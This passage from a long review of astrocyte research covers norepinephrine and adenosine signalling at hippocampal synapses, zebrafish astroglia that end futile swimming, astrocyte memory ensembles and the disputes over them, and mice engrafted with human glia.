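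The team stimulated axons from CA3 every 20 seconds and measured the response in CA1. Adding norepinephrine reduced the response to an average of 73% of its starting value, according to the figures in *Data from: Norepinephrine signals through astrocytes to modulate synapses* (2026). The cause was on the sending side of the synapse. In recordings of very few synapses at a time, more spikes failed to produce any response, but the successful responses were as large as before.

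Norepinephrine released by the mice's own neurons also had this effect. The researchers put a light-sensitive protein into locus coeruleus cells and flashed light at the slice once per second for ten minutes. That rate is at the low end of these cells' normal background rate of 1 to 3 spikes per second. The synapses weakened modestly within 20 seconds of the first flash and recovered within two minutes of the last.

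Experiments with drugs showed that the effect depended on the α1A norepinephrine receptor. This was surprising because receptors of this type usually raise calcium, and more calcium in an axon's ending should increase transmitter release. The effect also required about 12 times as much norepinephrine as expected from how tightly it binds to the receptor. Both findings suggested that the receptor affected the synapse indirectly.

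The researchers then suppressed calcium signaling in astrocytes in three ways. They gave astrocytes either iβARK, a protein fragment that interrupts signals from receptors like α1A, or CalEx, a pump that expels calcium from the cell. The third method was a drug, thapsigargin, which stops cells from refilling their calcium stores. Unlike the other two, it acts on every cell in the slice. The researchers also deleted the α1A receptor from neurons in some mice and from astrocytes in others.

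To find out what the astrocytes release, researchers blocked steps in a known chemical pathway. In this pathway, enzymes outside the cells convert ATP into adenosine, which acts on A1 receptors at the axon terminal and reduces transmitter release.

| Intervention | What happened to norepinephrine's effect |
|---|---|
| iβARK in astrocytes | About 21% remained |
| CalEx in astrocytes | A similar small part remained |
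| Thapsigargin | A similar small part remained |
| α1A receptor deleted from neurons | No change |
| α1A receptor deleted from astrocytes | Disappeared |
| A1 receptors blocked with drugs | Disappeared |
| Adenosine broken down by an added enzyme | Disappeared |
| Mice unable to make adenosine from ATP outside cells | Disappeared |
| A1 receptor deleted from many CA3 neurons | Fell by 59% |

Adenosine itself still weakened the synapses when the astrocytes were silent or lacked the receptor, so these manipulations hadn't damaged the synapses' ability to respond to it.

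The 21% of the effect that remained with iβARK may also have come from astrocytes, since iβARK blocked only about three quarters of the calcium response to norepinephrine. Alternatively, astrocytes might account for 70 to 80% of the effect, and norepinephrine's direct action on neurons for the rest. The receptor deletions favor the first explanation, because removing the receptor from astrocytes eliminated the effect.

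Those deletions were incomplete. In the 2024 version of the study, intact copies of the receptor gene were 46% less common in the treated neurons than in untreated cells from the same tissue, and 37% less common in the treated astrocytes. This matters most for the neurons, because a partial deletion could explain why deleting the gene there changed nothing. The published version also tested the deletion's effect in CA1 neurons. Norepinephrine normally draws a small current into these neurons, and those with the deletion no longer showed it. (So norepinephrine does act on neurons directly, although this action doesn't weaken the synapses.) But the test covered only the receiving neurons, and the weakening happens in the endings of the sending neurons in CA3.

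The evidence has other limits. The deletion experiments used norepinephrine added to the bath, while the experiments with light tested the receptor's role only with a drug that reaches all cells. The team also inferred that astrocytes release ATP from the effects of blocking the later steps, without measuring the release.

### What the norepinephrine result changes

Fiacco and McCarthy criticize, among other methods, bathing a slice in a substance that many cell types can detect. Lefton's team used this method, but then removed the receptor from one cell type at a time, which addresses most of the objection. Savtchouk and Volterra had called this comparison the most convincing approach available.

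The result is hard to reconcile with Agulhon's. In both cases, a receptor of the same general class caused a large calcium rise in astrocytes, but transmission fell by about a quarter with norepinephrine and didn't change with the foreign receptor. Savtchouk and Volterra may still be right that the foreign receptor produced an unnatural signal. But the size and spread of the calcium rise can't alone explain why transmission didn't change, since the rise caused by norepinephrine was also large and widespread. The adenosine pathway also doesn't support the claims that astrocytes release glutamate from vesicles, which have to be judged on their own evidence.

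In slices of neocortex, norepinephrine strengthens LTP, and *Role for astroglial α1-adrenoreceptors in gliotransmission and control of synaptic plasticity in the neocortex* (2015) found that blocking vesicle release from astrocytes significantly reduced this effect. Norepinephrine also had no notable effect on synaptic currents in neurons separated from their astrocytes. *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (Chen, Duque and colleagues, 2025) found a similar ATP and adenosine pathway in larval zebrafish.

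Astrocytes don't always affect synapses in the same direction. *Hes5+ astrocytes potentiate primary afferent Aδ and C fiber-mediated excitatory synaptic transmission* (2025) reports that stimulating certain astrocytes in the spinal cord strengthened excitatory synapses. The effect depended on the site where glycine binds to NMDA receptors, a type of glutamate receptor. Kevin Guttenplan, who worked on a related study in flies, told The Transmitter that the link between calcium and its effects is less clear in astrocytes than in neurons (*Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior*). In his experiments, astrocytes with raised calcium activated neurons, whereas earlier studies had found that such astrocytes inhibited neurons. A model in which every rise in astrocyte calcium weakens synapses would fit the results from Lefton's slices but not those from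 the spinal cord.

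## What astrocytes do in behaving animals

The slice experiments with norepinephrine could show that astrocytes weaken synapses, but not whether animals use this effect. The clearest evidence that they do comes from larval zebrafish. Cells much like mammalian astrocytes seem to keep a running total of the fish's failed attempts to swim, and when the total gets high enough, the fish stops trying to swim for a while.

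### Zebrafish that stop swimming

A zebrafish larva tends to swim in the direction of any pattern moving past it, which helps it hold its position in a current. In experiments, researchers fix the larva in jelly with its tail free and project moving stripes onto the chamber floor. A computer tracks the tail and normally shifts the stripes backward with each swim, as if the fish had moved forward. If the researchers turn off this feedback, so that swimming has no visible effect, the fish swims harder, sometimes with large struggling movements, and then stops for tens of seconds.

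Yu Mu and colleagues used this kind of virtual reality in 2019 while recording calcium throughout the fish's brain. Certain neurons that release norepinephrine responded specifically to failed swims. Calcium built up in the fish's astrocyte-like cells (astroglia) as the failures accumulated. By killing some cells and activating others with light or drugs, the team found that the norepinephrine neurons gradually activated the astroglia, which then suppressed swimming. A drug that blocks the α1 norepinephrine receptor abolished the astroglia's calcium response to norepinephrine and made the fish less likely to give up.

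The same circuit also responds to low oxygen. In *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use*, researchers destroyed these norepinephrine neurons with a laser, which almost completely removed the effect of low oxygen on fast activity in neurons and astroglia. The total that astroglia accumulate may therefore reflect a more general need to change behavior, with failed swims as one of several inputs.

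### From norepinephrine to adenosine

Astroglia don't control muscles, so they must affect swimming through neurons. Chen and colleagues worked out how, and found that when swimming stops working, norepinephrine first makes the fish swim harder and later makes them pause. With α1 norepinephrine receptors blocked, 14 fish spent less time passive than 16 untreated fish, but still swam harder at first. Blocking β norepinephrine receptors in 15 fish greatly reduced the extra effort and had no consistent effect on passivity. The later pause therefore seems to need the astroglia's calcium signal, but the early burst of effort doesn't.

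The researchers then bred fish with a green sensor for ATP outside the astroglia and a red sensor for calcium inside them. During futile swimming, calcium rose first and then ATP, and both took tens of seconds to fade. Astroglial calcium events always came with a rise in ATP, but activity in neurons didn't reliably predict one. When the team gave astroglia a pump that expels calcium, ATP rose less and the fish spent less time passive. Activating the astroglia raised ATP even when a drug blocked the neurons' spikes. These experiments gave more direct evidence of ATP release than Lefton's team had from mouse slices.

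As in the mouse slices, the ATP acts only after it is converted to adenosine. A drug that blocks ATP receptors did not reduce passivity, but one that blocks the last enzyme in the conversion did (16 treated fish were compared with 16 untreated fish). Adenosine then activates neurons in the lateral medulla, part of the hindbrain, and these inhibit swimming. Adenosine acted through the A2B receptor in the fish but through A1 in the mice, so a simulation that copied the effect on synapses from one animal to the other would get the mechanism wrong.

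Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, reduced the response of the lateral medulla neurons in five fish and shortened their pauses. Some of the response remained, so either the drug blocked the receptors incompletely or the neurons receive another signal.

Chen and colleagues describe the whole arrangement as feedforward inhibition, in which one input causes both quick excitation and the delayed inhibition that ends it. Networks of neurons do this within milliseconds, but here the delay and the inhibition last for seconds to tens of seconds.

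Some of the evidence comes from activating astroglia artificially, which can produce unnatural calcium signals. Chen and colleagues reply that activating astroglia with light made the fish behave much as they did when swimming was futile. In another experiment, they activated astroglia with a drug that raised calcium across large parts of the brain, and they concede that regions outside the lateral medulla may have contributed to the effect. But the case doesn't depend on these experiments, because blocking the pathway at several points also reduced passivity triggered by the fish's own failures.

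### A leaky sum with a threshold

The build-up of astroglial calcium resembles a leaky sum, which grows with each new input and shrinks between inputs. Let *A* stand for the total, updated once per second:

New *A* = 0.95 × old *A* + number of failed swims in that second

The fish stops when *A* reaches 12 and starts again when *A* falls below 4. The numbers and the assumption of two thresholds are illustrative.

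If *A* starts at zero and the fish fails once per second, *A* is 1 after one second, 1.95 after two and about 8.0 after ten. It reaches 12.1 after 18 seconds, and the fish stops swimming. Without new failures, *A* falls by 5% per second and drops below 4 after another 22 seconds, when the fish tries again.

If the fish instead fails once every two seconds, *A* never gets above about 10.3, because at that level the leak removes as much between failures as each failure adds, so this fish would keep swimming indefinitely. If the decision depended on a simple count, both fish would stop after the same number of failures. The leak makes it depend on how closely the failures follow one another.

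The model would also need a fast excitatory term to reproduce the initial burst of effort. The experiments do not show that calcium holds all of the memory of past failures. Adenosine also lingers, and the lateral medulla neurons remain active for some time, so the real system probably has several slowly decaying quantities.

Each update in the example takes one multiplication, one addition and one or two comparisons. Norepinephrine activates astroglia widely and almost simultaneously, so one total might be enough for this behavior. Chen and colleagues suggest that the effects could still differ by region, for example because adenosine receptors or the enzymes that make adenosine vary. A simulation would then need more than one total, but their experiments don't show how many.

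### Fly astrocytes that change their own sensitivity

The example assumes that a failed swim always adds the same amount. In fruit fly larvae, however, an astrocyte's response to one chemical can depend on whether it has recently detected another. Ma, Stork and colleagues (2016) studied how fly astrocytes respond to tyramine and octopamine, the insect counterparts of norepinephrine, in *Neuromodulators signal through astrocytes to alter neural circuit activity and behavior*. Members of the same laboratory extended this work in *GPCR signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity* (Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025).

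The 2024 preprint *Adrenergic signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity* describes tests on nervous systems removed from larvae, with a toxin blocking the neurons' spikes. The astrocytes at first showed no calcium response to dopamine, glutamate, acetylcholine or GABA, but responded strongly to all four about three minutes after the researchers added tyramine.

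Tyramine raises calcium in astrocytes, but when researchers raised calcium by a similar amount through a different channel, the astrocytes stayed unresponsive. Astrocytes became responsive to dopamine because of a drop in cyclic AMP, a small molecule that carries signals inside cells. When cyclic AMP falls, the astrocyte withdraws fewer dopamine receptors from its surface. Responses to glutamate and acetylcholine depend on the same tyramine receptor but on some other mechanism inside the cell. Researchers who track only calcium can therefore miss an astrocyte's new sensitivity to dopamine until dopamine arrives.

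The change in sensitivity can reverse the effect of dopamine on a circuit. Adding dopamine normally made the larva's dopamine-releasing neurons less active. When a drug kept receptors on the cell surface, dopamine made these neurons much more active, but only if the astrocytes had the dopamine receptor.

Living larvae whose astrocytes lacked that receptor crawled normally but took longer to turn over after being rolled onto their backs. Larvae whose astrocytes withdrew fewer receptors from the cell surface turned over faster. These results show that dopamine receptors on astrocytes matter for this behavior, but not that tyramine changes the astrocytes' sensitivity while a larva is trying to right itself.

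Guttenplan and colleagues found a similar effect in rat astrocytes grown in a dish, where norepinephrine made the cells respond to doses of dopamine that were otherwise too small. It is unclear whether mammalian astrocytes switch fully on and off, as the fly cells seem to, or become gradually more sensitive. A simulation could represent either with as little as one slowly changing number per astrocyte. They also speculate that an astrocyte might adjust its sensitivity separately in different parts of its territory, which would require many more numbers per cell.

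### Astrocytes tagged during learning

Experiments on memory in mice are harder to interpret. The usual task is contextual fear conditioning, in which a mouse receives mild foot shocks in a chamber and later freezes when it returns there. Cells active during learning switch on a gene called *Fos*. Researchers can link other genes to *Fos* to tag these cells, and then reactivate or silence only the tagged ones.

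The evidence that neurons hold memories sets a high standard for similar claims about astrocytes. *Are parts of the memory trace found in the 'astroengram?'* (Brzostowicki, 2026) describes two experiments that helped establish the engram, the set of cells whose renewed activity brings a memory back. In 2009, Sheena Josselyn's group found that destroying neurons recruited during fear learning erased the memory, while destroying a similar number of random neurons did not. In 2012, Steve Ramirez and colleagues reactivated fear-linked neurons and made mice freeze in a place where they had never received a shock.

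Williamson, Kwon and colleagues, in Benjamin Deneen's laboratory at Baylor College of Medicine, applied similar methods to hippocampal astrocytes in a 2024 *Nature* paper. An hour and a half after conditioning, 2 to 3% of these astrocytes contained the Fos protein according to The Transmitter's *Astrocytes star in memory storage, recall*, or 2 to 4% according to the review *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity*. Over the whole experiment, the tagging method labeled 10 to 20% of astrocytes in two parts of the hippocampus. This is several times the share that contained Fos after conditioning, so some of the tagged cells may have had little to do with the fear memory.

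*Recent optical approaches for anatomical and functional dissection of neuron–astrocyte circuitry* describes an experiment that labeled only astrocytes, using mice in which the drug tamoxifen switches on an enzyme in those cells. Cells were tagged only if they had both this enzyme and an active *Fos* switch. Tagged astrocytes had larger and longer calcium signals and tended to lie close to synapses of engram neurons.

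When the researchers reactivated the tagged astrocytes with a drug, the mice froze in a neutral chamber. Activating other astrocytes did not make them freeze. Reactivation also increased activity in the engram neurons, which is plausibly how the astrocytes caused the freezing.

Tagged astrocytes made more NFIA, a protein that controls which genes a cell uses. Deleting the *NFIA* gene from these astrocytes prevented mice from recalling the fear memory unless the researchers activated the engram neurons directly. In these mice, at least, the neurons still held enough of the memory to produce the behavior.

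### Ensembles at recall and sequences in time

In *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory* (Dewa and colleagues, 2025), a group led by Jun Nagai at Japan's RIKEN Center for Brain Science looked for tagged astrocytes across the brain. They compared mice tagged at conditioning with mice tagged when they returned to the chamber 24 hours later. One control group received no shocks, and another received shocks but stayed in its home cage the next day. A week later, they imaged the brains and counted tagged astrocytes in 677 regions, which covered about 81% of the brain. The freezing data include 12 shocked mice.

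Astrocyte *Fos* rose sharply at recall. According to Brzostowicki, the first experience had increased the number of receptors for adrenaline-like signals in a subset of astrocytes in the amygdala, a region important for fear. This primed the cells to respond when the mouse returned to the chamber the next day. Williamson's team had already seen some *Fos* in hippocampal astrocytes soon after conditioning, so the two findings may conflict on when the ensembles form, or the timing may differ between regions.

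The RIKEN team also weakened signaling in astrocytes with iβARK, the protein fragment that Lefton's team had used in slices. Based on the results, Nagai thinks the astrocyte ensembles help keep a memory consistent from one recall to the next. *Beyond neurons* (Bakr and Salama, 2026) likewise describes the ensembles as stabilizing memories that neurons have retrieved.

Some of the evidence involves reward rather than fear. Marta Navarrete's group at the Cajal Neuroscience Center in Spain trained mice to link a flash of light with sugar water from one of two dispensers. In the nucleus accumbens, a region that processes reward, they used a tool called AstroLight to tag astrocytes that were active during training. Reactivating the tagged cells strengthened the mice's preference for one dispenser, and silencing them made the mice visit both more evenly.

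In September 2026, Ryan Senne, Ramirez and colleagues reported in *Nature Neuroscience* that hippocampal astrocytes become active in a repeatable order. *Your brain's support cells keep their own time* (Hunterton, 2026) describes the experiment. Fourteen mice each received four shocks during about five and a half minutes in a chamber, while a tiny microscope on each mouse's head recorded calcium in its astrocytes. After each shock, calcium peaked at different times in different astrocytes. Most peaked within a few seconds, though the full sequence lasted tens of seconds.

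Similar sequences appeared when mice later returned to the same chamber without shocks, but not when they entered a new one, so they are probably not a simple reflex to pain. The mice also froze slightly less during a sequence, which suggests that the sequences don't simply accompany the expression of fear. Nobody has yet blocked the sequences to test whether memory suffers. The astrocytes could be following an ordered signal from neurons. The microscope also could not detect activity in the astrocytes' finest branches.

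The amygdala may also depend on astrocytes. In *Astrocytes enable amygdala neural representations supporting memory*, Bukalo, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) claim that astrocytes help enable the neural activity that represents a memory in this region. On their account, the neurons still hold the representation itself.

### Objections to the memory experiments

Freezing is a crude measure of memory, because a mouse might freeze from general fear without recalling anything. If a mouse with altered astrocytes fails to freeze, it may have forgotten the shocks or it may be less afraid. Ciaran Murphy-Royal, a neuroscientist at the University of Montreal, told Brzostowicki that separating emotional state from memory will be a challenge for the field. His group reduced the number of receptors for adrenaline-like stress signals on astrocytes in the mouse amygdala. The mice became fearless and walked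 to the edge of a raised platform to look over the side.

The control in Williamson's study partly addresses this concern. Activating untagged astrocytes didn't cause freezing, so the effect wasn't due to astrocyte activation in general. But the tagged cells were close to engram neurons and may have excited them. Murphy-Royal suggests checking whether mice freeze only in response to a cue they have learned to fear.

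The artificial signals may also be unlike anything an astrocyte normally produces. Ramirez warns that different tools may give different results, though his own group favors a role for astrocytes in memory. Drugs that act on engineered receptors work for longer than natural signals, and the effects of light in astrocytes are hard to predict. Astrocytes also share signals through gap junctions, so activating a tagged cell might activate its untagged neighbors.

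Deleting a gene has different drawbacks. Yongjie Yang of Tufts University pointed out that Williamson's team removed *Fos* from astrocytes before the mice learned anything, so the loss could have impaired memory by making the cells less healthy in general. A similar concern applies to deleting NFIA. The review *Astrocytes as Active Participants in Memory* reports that astrocytes without it have simpler shapes and fewer, weaker calcium signals. However, *Astrocytes in Fear Memory Processing* reports that deleting NFIA only from the tagged astrocytes left other behaviors that depend on the hippocampus intact. General poor health in the hippocampus would probably have affected those behaviors too.

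Navarrete argues that her experiments meet both of the usual tests for an engram, since reactivating the astrocytes changed behavior and silencing them weakened the learned preference. She concludes that astrocytes are "necessary and also sufficient for memory". The silencing result supports necessity for that preference, but sufficiency is much harder to accept because the neurons were working normally throughout. Astrocytes could pass both tests by controlling whether a memory is expressed, without storing the memory themselves.

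Nagai thinks it is too early to call astrocytes part of the engram. He says no experiment has shown that they can turn a memory on and off as cleanly as neurons can.

### Mistaken cell labels

Some studies may have attributed signals to astrocytes that came from other cells. In 2024, Francisco Quintana's group at Harvard reported that astrocytes retain a kind of immune memory. After one exposure to inflammatory molecules, the cells showed a stronger genetic response to the next. This differs from remembering a place, but the dispute over the finding shows how easily researchers can misidentify the cells responsible.

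Shane Liddelow's group at New York University reanalyzed the published data and concluded that immune cells had contaminated the cultured astrocytes, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. The group also argued that, in a mouse model of multiple sclerosis, Quintana's team had labeled white blood cells and microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, as astrocytes. Quintana said he was preparing a response. Deneen called the possible contamination concerning but said it did not invalidate the finding, because he still considered the evidence from the mice strong.

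A similar dispute concerns a 2025 study by Michael Wheeler's group at Harvard. The researchers restrained mice for six hours a day for 18 days, which made the mice freeze more during fear conditioning. They linked this effect partly to a subgroup of astrocytes in the amygdala. Anonymous commenters suggested that these cells might be neurons or a mixture of cell types. Wheeler told The Transmitter that the cells had astrocyte markers and lacked those of other cell types, and that several independent methods supported the conclusions.

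Neither dispute directly undermines the tagging experiments, which identify astrocytes with a genetic switch. But such a switch can be active in a few unintended cells, which would be a particular problem in memory experiments because reactivating engram neurons is enough to make a mouse freeze. Dheeraj Roy of the University at Buffalo says that engineered viruses can now target astrocytes with 90 to 95% specificity while avoiding the surrounding neurons.

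### Storing, selecting or supporting memories

Researchers who say astrocytes matter to memory can mean different things. One is that astrocytes might store some of a memory's content, so that their state helps specify what happened and where. Senne's sequences fit this idea because they reappeared in one chamber but not in another. The idea also fits a finding, cited in *The Role of Astrocytes in Synaptic Dysfunction and Memory Deficits*, that calcium stays raised in some astrocytes for as long as a fear memory lasts and falls when the mouse unlearns the fear.

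Williamson's reactivation result also fits the idea that astrocytes store memories, but the astrocytes may instead have worked by exciting engram neurons that already held the memory. Josselyn suggests that astrocytes act as a pointer to the engram, and the NFIA rescue experiment fits this better than storage. Mathematical models allow for storage in astrocytes, but no animal experiment has yet found memory content in them that the neurons lacked.

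Astrocytes might instead select which memories last. The best evidence for this is the RIKEN finding that an emotional experience primed certain astrocytes and a repeat a day later activated them. To select memories, a cell would need only a temporary tag marking nearby synapses as worth strengthening, not a record of the event. Murphy-Royal notes that the astrocytes' calcium response in Nagai's study lasted no more than about two weeks. This counts against lifelong storage in those cells, but selection could easily finish in that time.

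The most modest possibility is that astrocytes maintain the conditions neurons need to learn and recall. Bukalo and colleagues' emphasis on astrocytes enabling neural representations fits this, as does the finding that losing NFIA damages astrocytes. The review of memory deficits also reports that raising calcium in amygdala astrocytes through one class of receptors impairs fear memory, and so does deleting a receptor of that class from astrocytes. This would make sense if neurons need the signal to stay within a certain range, though the two experiments may have involved different parts of the brain.

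Selection currently seems to explain the RIKEN results best, and support is enough to explain most of the others. Researchers could test between the two by silencing astrocytes only while a mouse recalls a memory. If the cells support recall, the mouse should do worse immediately and recover once they work again. If they select what lasts, the mouse should recall the memory normally that day but less well on later days. Nagai says the tools for this don't exist yet, because iβARK stays in the astrocytes permanently and researchers can't restrict its effect to a chosen moment.

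## Mice given human glial cells

If human astrocytes process more information than mouse astrocytes, a mouse that grows up with human ones might learn better. Maiken Nedergaard, Steven Goldman and their co-workers at the University of Rochester, who had also worked on Oberheim's comparison of human and rodent astrocytes, tested this by putting human glia into newborn mice. They reported in *Forebrain engraftment by human glial progenitor cells enhances synaptic plasticity and learning* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2013) that the mice learned better. The improvement seems to depend on a chemical that makes synapses easier to strengthen, so the glia may not be doing any extra computation.

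### Making a glial chimera

A chimera is an animal with cells from more than one individual or species. To make a glial chimera, researchers start with glial progenitors, immature cells that can divide and turn into astrocytes or oligodendrocytes. In the procedure described in *Astrocyte alterations in neurodegenerative pathologies and their modeling*, these cells come from human fetuses 17 to 22 weeks old. Davila, Thibault and colleagues (2013) explain in *Recent molecular approaches to understanding astrocyte function in vivo* that Han's team sorted the cells with antibodies and grew them in conditions that favored astrocytes. The team then used a virus to add a gene for a green fluorescent protein, so that they could later tell the human cells from mouse cells.

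The team injected the cells into the forebrains of newborn mice whose immune systems were too weak to reject them. Scientific American's *Human Brain Cells Make Mice Smart* reports that the researchers examined the brains between two weeks and 20 months later. The human cells had spread through the cortex and hippocampus. In mice aged 12 to 20 months, they had also reached deeper structures, including the amygdala and thalamus, according to Emory Neuroethics Journal Club's *Can Human Brain Tissue Make Mice Smarter?* (2013).

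Some of the human cells became astrocytes with their usual large size and complex shape. They formed gap junctions with mouse astrocytes, and calcium signals traveled through the human cells three times as fast as through the mouse cells. Human astrocytes can therefore develop their unusual size and signaling speed outside a human brain.

Many of the injected cells never became astrocytes. In a 2014 abstract quoted by Medical Xpress (2014), Martha Windrem, one of Han's co-authors, and her colleagues reported that the human progenitors multiplied and spread while the number of mouse progenitors fell. After a year, the progenitors in the forebrain were mostly, and often entirely, human. But the human cells were more likely to remain progenitors in mice with normal myelin, the insulation around axons, than in a mutant strain that lacks it. A mouse can therefore have only human progenitors and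 still have many mouse astrocytes.

Vieira, Mariani and colleagues (2023), in *Young glial progenitor cells competitively replace aged and diseased human glia*, found that young human progenitors displace older human ones too, so the takeover also isn't a sign that human glia work better.

### Learning and long-term potentiation

Han's team compared the mice with human glia to ungrafted mice and to mice given glial progenitors from other mice. The mice with human glia did better on four measures of learning but did not differ on several other tests.

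| Test | What it measures | Mice with human glia |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual fear conditioning | Learning to fear a chamber where shocks occurred | Learned better |
| Tone fear conditioning | Learning to fear a tone that comes with a shock | Learned better |
| Barnes maze | Finding and remembering an escape hole | Took about half the time |
| Object-location memory | Noticing that a familiar object has moved | Noticed more reliably |
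| Sociability | Interest in other mice | No difference |
| Pain threshold | Sensitivity to pain | No difference |
| Reaction time | Speed of response | No difference |

The Emory group presents the last three tests as checks on the animals' welfare, but these tests also help explain the learning results. If the human-grafted mice had felt the shocks more strongly, they could have learned to fear them sooner without better memories. The maze and object tests don't involve shocks, so a difference in fear of shocks can't account for all four results.

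HuffPost's *Mouse-Human Brain Mashup Makes Mice Smarter, May Help Explain How We Evolved* (2013) reports that ordinary mice learned nothing over three days of the same treatment. Mice usually learn to fear shocks quickly, so the training was probably weak. The fear result may therefore show that mice with human glia need less training, but it is little evidence of how much they could eventually learn.

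The researchers also recorded from hippocampal slices. Synapses responded more strongly to single stimuli when human glia were present. Long-term potentiation (LTP) was larger, lasted longer and took much less stimulation to produce than in slices from mice given mouse glia. This matches the behavior well, since synapses that strengthen after less stimulation could let a mouse learn from less training.

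### How TNF-alpha could produce the improvement

Davila and colleagues list several explanations that the team ruled out. The neurons did not have more NMDA receptors, which usually trigger LTP, and their axon endings did not release more glutamate. The background level of adenosine had not changed, and the glia did not release more D-serine. The study, though often cited as evidence that astrocytes influence synapses, therefore doesn't support the D-serine mechanism from Henneberger's slice experiments.

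The remaining explanation involves TNF-alpha, a molecule best known as an inflammatory signal. *Clever glia* (Spitzer, Agathou and Karadottir, 2013) describes human astrocytes releasing TNF-alpha, which causes neurons to move more AMPA receptors to their synapses. These receptors produce most of the fast response to glutamate. With more of them, each signal produces a larger voltage change, so a neuron needs fewer signals to reach the threshold for LTP.

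Suppose, for illustration, that synapses strengthen only when their combined input reaches 10 units. If each active synapse contributes 1 unit, ten must be active together. If extra receptors raise each contribution to 1.25 units, eight are enough. A simulation could reproduce this change by storing larger synaptic weights, without performing more operations per signal or modeling the astrocyte.

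The main evidence for this explanation is that drugs against TNF-alpha removed the improvement in both LTP and learning. However, other studies found that extra TNF-alpha does harm. In *Microglia TREM2R47H Alzheimer-linked variant enhances excitatory transmission and reduces LTP*, Ren, Yao and colleagues studied rats with a gene variant that raises TNF-alpha. The rats' synapses responded more strongly, as in Han's mice, but their LTP was weaker. In *Neuroinflammatory TNFα Impairs Memory via Astrocyte Signaling*, researchers raised TNF-alpha in the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus where Han's team had recorded stronger responses. The increase set off signals in astrocytes that altered synapses. The same signaling impaired memory for places in a mouse model of multiple sclerosis.

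These findings may be compatible if a small, steady increase in TNF-alpha helps learning and a large one harms it. But they mean that extra TNF-alpha doesn't reliably improve learning, so the amount, the timing or some other property of human glia must also matter.

### What the controls leave open

The study's most important control was the group of mice given mouse glia. They had the same kind of operation and received extra progenitors, but neither their LTP nor their learning improved. Surgery and a larger supply of young glia therefore can't explain the improvements in the mice given human glia.

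This control can't show whether the benefit came from a special property of human astrocytes or from the mouse brain's reaction to foreign cells. Mice with weakened immune systems can accept a graft, but they still have microglia, which can release TNF-alpha. The drugs can't distinguish between these explanations either, because they counteract TNF-alpha whichever cells release it. Rat glia would be a useful control, since they are foreign to a mouse but rat astrocytes are smaller than human ones.

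Human astrocytes might also absorb glutamate and potassium from around synapses at a different rate than mouse astrocytes, which the tests for glutamate release and D-serine don't measure. Davila and colleagues describe experiments in which rises in calcium made mouse astrocytes take up potassium, which changed the currents in nearby neurons without the astrocytes releasing any transmitter. Human astrocytes in the grafted mice had twice the electrical input resistance of mouse astrocytes, so they may well handle ions differently.

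Still, the drug experiments are evidence against clearance as the main cause, because a difference in clearance should have persisted when the drugs blocked TNF-alpha. For the same reason, they are evidence against the main cause being a permanent change that human glia made to the brain's wiring as the mice grew up. Either could have contributed, but apparently neither was enough without TNF-alpha.

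It is also unclear which human cells were responsible. A review by Davila and colleagues points out that progenitors that never matured might have improved learning. The reviewers also wonder whether varicose projection astrocytes, which Oberheim's team had found only in the deep layers of the cortex, had grown in the hippocampus. Davila's coauthors include Todd Fiacco and Cendra Agulhon, prominent critics of gliotransmission, though they call this study an important step forward. Ben Barres told HuffPost that the findings strongly suggested human astrocytes were better at controlling synapses, but that the study had not shown the cells to be genetically normal inside a mouse brain. If they weren't, researchers might learn little from the mice about what astrocytes do in people.

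None of these controls tests whether the glia were computing. The fast calcium waves and the better learning occurred in the same animals, but human astrocytes differ from mouse astrocytes in many ways, and any of those differences could have improved the learning.

### Later chimeras

More than a decade after Han's experiment, no independent laboratory appears to have repeated its learning tests with healthy human glia and reported the same improvement. The claim that human glia make mice learn better therefore still seems to rest on that experiment. *Modeling and Targeting Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models*, a 2022 review, mentions only a few later studies that used the same approach.

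The engraftment itself is better established. In *Systemic HIV-1 infection produces a unique glial footprint in humanized mouse brains* (2017), researchers injected 50,000 or 100,000 human neural progenitors into each newborn mouse. Six months later they found human cells in the cortex, hippocampus, midbrain and cerebellum, and a large proportion looked like astrocytes.

The closest thing to a replication is *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice* (2022), which used human glial progenitors with and without a mutation in *PSEN1*, a gene linked to inherited Alzheimer's disease. Spatial learning and memory improved, especially in male mice, but the researchers linked the improvement to the mutation, so the study doesn't confirm that human glia in general improve learning.

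This study also strengthens the doubts about Han's interpretation. Most of the human cells became oligodendrocyte precursors, so better learning may not require many human astrocytes. The mutation also made pathways for healing wounds and growing blood vessels more active in the mouse's own cells. Human glia made male mice spend less time motionless in the forced swim test, in which a mouse can't climb out of the water. A graft that makes mice more active could shorten their times in a maze without improving their memory. The researchers urge caution because the transplants have so many effects at once.

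Other chimeras show that glia can affect brain function by changing how the brain develops or how well its axons are insulated. In 2017 Windrem and her colleagues made chimeras with glia derived from people with childhood-onset schizophrenia. Hoffmann, Ziller and Spengler (2019), in *Progress in iPSC-Based Modeling of Psychiatric Disorders*, report altered development of both oligodendrocytes and astrocytes in chimeras of this kind. This suggests that glia could contribute to the disorder, but abnormal development could disrupt a brain whether or not its glia process information.

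Windrem, Schanz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Glial Progenitor Cells Effectively Remyelinate the Demyelinated Adult Brain*, transplanted healthy human glial progenitor cells into adult mice that lacked normal myelin. The cells spread through the forebrain and produced myelin, and the mice's function improved. The glia helped by insulating axons, which lets spikes travel faster. A transplant can therefore improve function without adding another layer of computation, although myelin probably doesn't explain Han's result, since Han's mice already had myelin.

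### A test of computation in the human cells

A more informative experiment would block calcium signals in the human cells alone. Researchers already use a virus to give those cells a fluorescent protein before transplanting them. They could also add the gene for CalEx, the calcium-expelling pump that Lefton's team used, and keep it switched off until the mouse is an adult. The brain would then develop with working human glia, and the pump would interfere with calcium signals only during training. A second group of mice given mouse glia with the same pump would show how much of any effect was specific to human cells.

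If blocking calcium removed the learning advantage, a fall in TNF-alpha could still be the cause, because astrocytes can release it when their calcium rises. To check, the researchers would need to measure TNF-alpha and restore it to its earlier level. If a steady supply brought the advantage back, a simulation would need only the right TNF-alpha level, or stronger synapses, to reproduce it. Deleting the TNF-alpha gene from the human cells before transplanting them would show whether the TNF-alpha came from those cells or from the mouse's own.

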